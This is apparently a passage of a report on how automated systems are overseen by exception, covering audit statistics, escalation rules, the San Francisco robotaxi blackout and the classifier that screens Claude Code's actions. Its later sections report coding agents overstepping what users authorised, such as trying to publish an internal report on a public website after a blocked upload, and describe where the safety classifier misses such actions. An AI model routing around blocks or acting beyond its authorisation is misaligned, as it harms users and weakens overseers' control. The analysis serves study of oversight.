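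People may be even more likely to miss problems that are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a mobile phone game in which players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, the result suggests that a person who reliably catches common faults may overlook a rare one.

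One traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The most direct solution is to avoid giving anyone the job of passive monitoring, but fewer than about 5 per cent of the studies surveyed in the 2019 review *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* recommended this.

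### How many misses could there be?

Misses don't appear in a log of alerts. To count them, someone has to check cases that the system did not flag, and there are usually too many to check them all. An auditor can check a random sample, but finding no misses in the sample only puts an upper limit on how many there could be overall, as in the hospital trials of fewer alarms.

Suppose a fraction p of the unflagged cases needed attention, and an auditor checks n of them at random. Each case has a 1 − p chance of being fine, so the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit, set this chance to 5 per cent:

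(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its limit holds with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 unflagged cases a day, there could still be up to about 100 misses a day even if 300 checks find none. If the audit finds one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the limit rises to about 158 a day.

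An audit can come back clean even when the detector has stopped working. The system in the earlier example takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the detector broke and flagged nothing, a daily random check of 300 actions would still find no harmful ones on 74 per cent of days, because 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74.

If 300 checks a day all come back clean for thirty days, the combined 9,000 checks lower the limit to about three misses a day. But combining them is valid only if the system and its work stayed much the same all month. A software update partway through could make the earlier checks irrelevant.

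The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every miss, which is doubtful because people often overlook rare targets. If the auditor recognises only 70 per cent of misses, 300 checks are equivalent to 210 by an auditor who recognises them all, and the limit rises from 100 misses a day to about 143.

### Four ways to look for misses

A random audit is only one way to look for misses, and designers can combine it with others.

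| Method | What it does well | What it can overlook | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Estimates the overall miss rate without relying on the system's own judgement | Rare problems, unless the sample is very large | Staff time, mostly spent on harmless cases |
| Risk-weighted audit | Finds more misses for the same effort | Problems in cases that look safe | Staff time, and a sensible measure of risk |
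| Planted test cases | Measure how many known problems the detector and the operator catch | Problems that nobody thought to plant | Operators' time, and precautions to keep the tests harmless |
| Second, independent detector | Catches problems that the first can't see | Blind spots that both detectors share | More false alerts |

A risk-weighted audit concentrates on cases that are more likely to be misses or would do more harm if missed. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 unflagged cases are risky, and 2 per cent of those are misses. A random audit of 300 cases would include about 30 risky ones and find an average of 0.6 misses among them. An audit of 200 risky cases and 100 ordinary ones would find about four misses among the risky cases.

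The drawback is that the auditor learns less about the other 9,000 cases. If the auditor checks 100 of them and finds no misses, the miss rate could still be 3 per cent, or 270 misses a day. This matters most if the auditor uses the system's own risk scores to pick the risky cases, because a system with a wrong model of the world may give its worst mistakes a low score. It is safer to define risk by the type of action, such as deleting data or doing something that can't be undone, and always to include some ordinary cases.

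Planted test cases get around the rarity of real anomalies because the tester knows how many were planted. Airports add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the image was a test. If an AI agent's monitor flags 95 of 100 planted commands, its true catch rate for commands of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. To get the same information from 100 real harmful actions, occurring at 10 a day, auditors would have to check 100,000 actions over 10 days.

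Planted problems can test the whole process, from the detector to the operator's response, and researchers have used them on people supervising coding agents. But the results apply only to the kinds of problem planted, and they may be too optimistic if the tests are easier than real problems or if operators learn to recognise them. A test command must also be harmless if somebody approves it.

A second detector works best when it uses different data and assumptions from the first. If one detector misses 5 per cent of problems and another misses 20 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if the second cannot detect half of the problems the first one misses, and catches 80 per cent of the rest, together they miss 3 per cent. A second copy of the same AI model, reading the same log, is likely to miss many of the same problems as the first.

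Two detectors can also help estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose the first finds 80 confirmed problems in a month, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first detector caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80 per cent. If it caught the same share of all problems, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 92 different problems, so about eight escaped both detectors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low, however, if both detectors tend to find the easy problems.

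The Tempe car had a second detector, Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well Volvo's system would have performed, but the NTSB also cites a track test in which the same car model avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

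Adding a detector also adds false alerts. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless actions, independently of each other, false alerts in the earlier example rise from about 500 a day to about 970. The designer can avoid this by using the second detector only to choose cases for the audit. The operator then gets no extra alerts, but the audit may uncover a problem too late to prevent the harm.

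### Can planted cases and task rotation improve detection?

Planting a few test cases measures how well people notice problems, and planting many might also help them notice more by making problems less rare. The direct evidence is thin. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people briefly searched for common targets, with good feedback, before a long search for rare ones. The warm-up reduced the effect of rarity for a while. The article suggests that radiologists might benefit from a similar warm-up, but nobody had yet tested it on them.

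Continuous planting would take a lot of work. Raising the share of problem cases from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent would require about 91 planted cases for every 10,000 real ones. At two minutes each, that is about three hours of a reviewer's time a day. Reviewers would probably also raise more false alarms, since people normally make fewer false alarms, as well as fewer correct detections, when problems are rare.

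Deliberately making the automation look worse is riskier. The designer Donald Norman has suggested that a self-driving car could keep its driver attentive by seeming less capable than it is. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators will stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Telling operators afterwards which cases were tests, as airports do, should reduce the loss of trust.

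Task rotation, in which people regularly take back part of the automated work, has more direct support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a similar flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at detecting the automation's failures. Some participants then monitored the engine gauges by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. A later experiment with 60 participants and the same kind of task found no significant benefit, so the effect may be fragile.

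Rotation also takes effort, and its timing matters. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* describes a 1995 experiment in which Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched tasks between people and automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but worked harder. Ten-minute turns seem less demanding. In another of their 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when people took a task back after 10 minutes of automation. The review also describes a driving simulator study in which people controlled the car better after handovers on a fixed schedule than after handovers triggered by looking away from the road.

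After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera would probably have detected the glances at the phone in Tempe, but it can't tell whether someone looking at the road is paying attention. Uber's changes didn't rely on planted cases or on rotation between human and automatic driving.

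## Who answers an escalation, and what happens when many arrive at once?

Detecting a problem in time achieves little if nobody answers the alert, or if the person who answers has no authority to act. Designers try to prevent both failures with an escalation rule, which has six parts. The table applies them to a driverless car that reaches a traffic light during a power cut. The details are invented.

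| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases go to a person? | The car can't tell whether it is safe to cross |
| Recipient | Who gets the case, and who is next in line? | Any free operator trained on traffic signals, then the shift supervisor |
| Time limit | How long does the system wait for each of them? | 20 seconds |
| Authority | What may the person decide, and may the system refuse? | The operator can tell the car to cross, but the car stays put if it detects traffic in the way |
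| Fallback | What happens if nobody answers? | The car turns away from the junction and parks |
| Record | What does the company keep? | The images, the question, the answer, the times and what the car did |

The time limit has to leave enough time for the fallback to finish. In the earlier refinery example, the drum will overflow at 14:20. If an automatic shutdown takes eight minutes, the system can't wait past 14:12 for an answer. Passing the case to a second person uses some of that time. Somebody has to decide about the spare pump by 14:10, so a supervisor who first hears of the problem at 14:09 has one minute to understand it.

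Designers should decide who has authority to act on an escalation as carefully as they decide when to escalate. An operator who can advise one car may have no power to halt the fleet, so the escalation rule should name someone who does. Letting the system overrule the operator protects against careless answers, but a machine can get stuck if it rejects every suggestion. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks this problem has had too little attention in automated driving.

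### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest fallback is to stop and wait. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes this as the default for AI agents in companies. An action goes ahead only if every relevant check has approved it, which engineers call failing closed. Tallam's design also has milder responses, such as narrowing what the agent may do, deferring an action until some condition holds, or undoing an action the agent has already taken.

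| Fallback | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing gets worse during the wait, as with an AI agent about to delete a database | The stopped machine is an obstacle, or the process needs constant control |
| Slow down or do less | Part of the work is safe without an answer, such as reading files but not changing them | Working slowly creates a new hazard, as on a motorway |
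| Continue | Stopping would do more harm than the action in doubt, as with an aircraft in flight | The system has misjudged the situation and nobody corrects it |

A moving vehicle can stop in several ways, some of which cause accidents. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts an October 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. A harmless rounding error triggered a false diagnostic alert that the car had lost track of its position. The driving software shut down in response, which was more dangerous than carrying on, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

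Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

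Many driverless cars that need help wait in the road. Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a safe fallback. On the industry's scale, which is separate from Sheridan's, a level 4 car must be able to handle failures without a person. If a car stops in a live lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for remote help, Smith says it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

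The harm from stopping also depends on how many machines stop at once. One stationary car delays the traffic behind it, but hundreds can block ambulances. A company will not discover this problem if it tests its fallback on only one car at a time.

### How many machines can one person serve?

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends on it. In its common form, the estimate is

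fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs one minute of help. While it flies without help, the operator has time to help nine others, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 10.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that drones also wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

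fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone waits an average of two minutes, the estimate falls from 10 drones to 4 (9 / 3 + 1). A system that sends requests to a queue, as Waymo's does, should remove most of the delay caused by operators not noticing problems, but not the delay caused by operators being busy.

The corrected formula is still rough. It treats waiting time as fixed, but every extra drone makes the queue longer. Both versions also use averages, so they work best when requests arrive at a fairly steady rate, which did not happen in San Francisco in December 2025.

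### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of its customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home.

When traffic signals are dark, Waymo's cars can treat a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask an operator to confirm that crossing is safe, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

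During the blackout, residents filmed Waymos standing at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Some had stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them. One man told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his flat.

The California Assembly committee's paper reports 1,593 long stops, in which a Waymo car stood still for two minutes or more. That is roughly one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, though some stops may have had other causes. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the same event, but this is probably also a count of stops, since Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city.

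City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. That evening, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

According to the SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and police officers or firefighters moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

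Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to a larger one. They had worked well enough in smaller power cuts. After this one, the company gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to deal with the most serious problems first.

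Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. City officials complained that it responded slowly and unreliably to the emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. Both sides agreed that police and firefighters were moving too many disabled cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes him calling the blackout "just a shot across the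 bow". He also asked what would happen after an earthquake.

The same article quotes Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments were described earlier and who has advised the US road safety regulator. She wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

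Soon after the event, Smith considered three explanations: the blackout might have cut the wireless link to the cars, the cars might have rejected their operators' advice, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the third explanation, but it doesn't show whether Waymo sorted the requests badly or had too few people to answer them. Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a jam, operators may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request as a separate problem.

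### Why staffing for the average fails

According to Waymo's figures from February 2026, about 70 operators are on duty for 3,000 cars. Waymo has disclosed only that an answer takes seconds on average, but if each request occupies an operator for 30 seconds, 70 operators can clear 140 requests a minute. A queue would then grow if each car asked for help more often than about once every 21 minutes. The fan-out formula gives the same threshold for one operator serving 43 cars.

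The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a request takes 10 seconds, each car can send at most about one every seven minutes. If requests take 30 seconds and Waymo still had 70 operators on duty for the 4,488 vehicles it had in November, each car could send only one every 32 minutes.

On an ordinary day, this could leave plenty of spare capacity. If each car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and keep an average of 25 operators busy. If the requests are unrelated, a busy moment in one city is usually offset by a quiet one elsewhere, so more than 40 operators would rarely be busy at once. A manager might therefore conclude that 70 were too many.

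Now suppose the power fails in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each sends a help request after every five minutes of driving. Those cars send 200 requests a minute and the other 2,000 cars send 33, which makes 233 a minute, but the operators can still clear only 140.

A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue does not grow forever. If operators answer in order of arrival, the queue levels off when each car in the blackout waits a little over four minutes for every five minutes it drives. About 450 of the 1,000 cars are then standing still at any moment. Cars in other cities also wait about four minutes, because they share the same operators.

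Answering 233 requests a minute would take about 117 operators. But if blackouts like this lasted eight hours a year in total, they would raise the yearly average only from 50 requests a minute to 50.2. The average barely shows these surges, which occur because the requests have a common cause and arrive together. The same thing happens in a control room when one failure sets off hundreds of alarms.

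Real queues could be worse than this example. A stopped car is in the way, so other cars may need help getting around it. Operators may also take longer on each request when streets are jammed. In San Francisco, the telephone hotline got busy at the same time as the queue, so emergency services struggled to reach Waymo when they most needed to.

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst hour, most of whom would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. Waymo's update does this for blackouts by giving all the cars information that operators would otherwise supply one car at a time. An operator could also answer once for a whole district, such as by confirming that the power is out and that every dark junction there is a four-way stop. That saves time, but a single wrong answer would affect hundreds of cars.

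Another option is to take cars off the road early, as Koopman recommended. In the example, the operators could keep up with about 530 cars in the blackout, so parking the other 470 would prevent the queue. This requires its own escalation rule. For instance, once 50 cars have waited more than two minutes, the system could stop accepting new rides and alert a manager with the authority to suspend the service. Those cars also have to be parked before the streets fill up, and some passengers would lose their ride during an emergency.

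A remedy designed for one cause may not help with another. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Better information about power cuts would have made no difference, and more operators might not have helped much.

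### When the operator's answer is wrong

An escalation can also fail even when somebody answers it quickly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

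The car then sent an operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" By the time the operator replied "No", four other vehicles had driven past the bus. The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The escalation replaced the car's correct action with an illegal one. A better rule would depend on which mistake does more harm. Waiting behind a bus that turns out to be parked delays the car by a minute, while passing one that is loading children could kill a child. The car could therefore treat "yes" as final but require a second operator to confirm a "no". This would add work to the queue, but only for the small share of requests that involve school buses.

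The case became part of an investigation that Senator Markey had opened on 3 February 2026, when he sent 14 questions to seven driverless vehicle companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is to the point where requests for help start to queue.

All seven companies also claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin case puts in doubt. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator there had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The senator especially criticises Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines, who need only a local licence. But the Austin operator was in the United States, so moving overseas work to the US would not have prevented the mistake.

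Some of the companies did disclose their latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no one has established a limit for giving advice.

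Latency matters if an operator is judging moving traffic. For a stopped car, a quarter of a second is trivial compared with several minutes in a queue. The senator's report has no figures on how long cars wait for a free operator.

### What the rules require

California has the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles summarises the regulations the state adopted on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed to driverless vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message.

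Since 1 July 2026, whoever answers an emergency call must also know the vehicle's situation, according to the Assembly committee. This should prevent another 53-minute wait on hold. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, not to requests from the cars. A company that is short of staff could comply by moving operators from the cars' queue to the telephone, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

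California leaves the number of operators to the companies. A January draft from the California DMV (2026) requires a company to describe how it assigns requests for help and decides how many people must be available to answer them. It sets no ratio of operators to cars and no maximum wait. Operators must be trained and certified for each type of request they handle, and must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the adopted rules, extends the section on remote assistants to commercial services such as Waymo's. Operators also need a valid driving licence, but the department has confirmed that a foreign one is enough.

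Companies must now report each "immobilization" too, including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck at the same time. Such reports would have given San Francisco's supervisors some of the information that Waymo withheld from them. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 10 minutes for an answer and then drives away doesn't count, so most of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would probably go unreported.

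The department also has more ways to enforce its rules. Under the old regulations it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. It can now reduce the size of a fleet, or limit where and when the cars operate. It could use these powers to tie the number of cars to a company's capacity to help them, although the rules don't require it to.

Since the spring, federal action has focused on driverless cars that block emergency services. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, told robotaxi companies to fix this by the end of the month, according to NewsTalk 1230's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is also writing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles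 behave on the road.

That same month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from interfering with emergency operations. After the Fourth of July gridlock, Mayor Lurie asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

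Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing his own bill. According to a press release (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the bill would cover operators' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. The reporting requirement could reveal how often cars need help, but the press release doesn't list a minimum number of operators.

The school bus problem also remains unresolved. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, a month before the Austin incident. In November 2026, after reports of further violations, federal regulators were investigating whether the update had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

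*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the proposal that deals most directly with staffing, a Washington, DC bill revised in November. The bill would let the city's taxi regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours. It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

A ratio of cars to operators would be easy to check, but it is a crude measure. One operator for every forty cars could be ample for software that seldom needs help and far too few for software that needs it every 10 minutes, and the ratio doesn't show what would happen in a blackout. A limit on how long cars may wait for an answer, tested in a simulated city-wide emergency, would address the San Francisco problem more directly.

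## Does exception-based oversight work for AI agents?

A coding agent usually has its own operator, the person who gave it the task, so it rarely waits in a queue for help. But it can make so many decisions that asking about each one takes up too much of the operator's time. To fix one bug, it may edit several files, install software and run dozens of commands, and the operator would have to respond to a request before each of these actions.

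Most of the published evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally used management by consent: by default, it asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder). This was safe as long as the user read the requests, but nobody could start a long task and walk away.

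### From asking every time to a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Those who tired of clicking could turn off the permission checks or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. But a sandbox takes work to set up and works poorly for tasks that need the network.

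Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with no permission checks. About half of command-line users had also written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is close to approving everything. Without automatic screening, these users would realistically have had very little protection.

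Auto mode uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to approve actions. Anthropic offered it as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the normal starting mode for everyone who uses the agent in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

### What happens to each action

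| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Actions that can't change anything go ahead, and so do actions that a narrow user rule already permits | Reading a file |
| Project files | Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later | Changing a line of code |
| Fast filter | The classifier gives a one-word answer on everything else, with an instruction to block when in doubt | Running a shell command |
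| Slower check | The same model reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, this time reasoning before it answers | Deleting old branches (versions of the code) from a shared server |
| Block | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue | Deleting only the user's own copies |
| Return to the human | After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over | The user approves or refuses each action |

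If no user is present when the limit is reached, the program shuts down. Even in auto mode, some actions need the user's approval, including attempts to delete critical folders and anything on the user's "always ask" list.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, so if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

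In most of the systems described so far, a flagged case goes to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar system for coding agents, which an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro had begun building before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Auto mode instead sends a blocked action back to the agent first, so the operator hears about it only if the agent asks or keeps getting blocked.

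This means false blocks do little harm, since the agent usually tries another way, but that way may be worse. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The classifier stopped that too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for other routes. It suggests letting users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out anything that would require the password.

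### Fewer false blocks, more misses

The slower check is meant to reduce false blocks. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the slower check also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly blocked. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

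In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, adding the slower check would cut false blocks from about 850 to 40 and raise the average number of misses from 0.7 to 1.7. By the cost rule, the slower check is worth adding unless a miss is nearly 800 times as bad as a false block. That ratio is plausible when a false block only makes the agent retry once and a miss could destroy a company's data.

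However, more false blocks would also bring back the interruptions. A long session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-block rate of 8.5 per cent, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of which were misses. By the usual statistical calculation, the true rate for similar cases could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

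Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that was better overall.

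In March, the company judged auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off their permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. By August it was making the stronger claim that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the prompts.

### People against the classifier

The main evidence for that claim is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, approving the agent's requests as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though no dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring.

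The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, which blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance didn't change with session length.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89 to only 89.6 per cent.

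The gap is so large that ordinary flaws in the study are unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands, but they do limit how far it applies. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and benefits if customers can leave their agents running for longer. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, so the comparison leaves out false alarms.

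The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had no work of their own to lose. Developers who could lose a week's work might read requests more carefully, or less carefully if they had a deadline. The drop after 50 requests looks like approval fatigue, but people who approve without reading also get through more requests, so they may account for more of the late ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

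The baseline is also typical rather than careful review. The experiment shows that most people facing a stream of routine requests will approve a dangerous one, but not what a specialist would do with two requests a day and time to investigate them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on.

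The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. None of these comparisons with human reviewers measures the further danger of deliberate attacks on an agent or its classifier.

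### Why users reject plans but approve commands

By August, users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests for single actions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through commands.

That is probably part of the explanation, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver as well as growing trust. This matters when software uses past approvals to decide what to permit in future. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both separate a one-off approval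 from permission that lasts for a session or longer.

The contrast still suggests that reviewing a plan is a better use of people's attention than reviewing each command. Users see the plan once, before the work starts, and can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command interrupts them during something else and often means little without the rest of the task. Approving the plan doesn't make the commands safe, though, because the agent may depart from it or carry it out in a harmful way.

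### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

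These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and nobody outside the company knows how many sessions each mode produced or how often they were flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000, which reverses the ranking. If both modes were flagged at the same rate, the ranking would stay the same.

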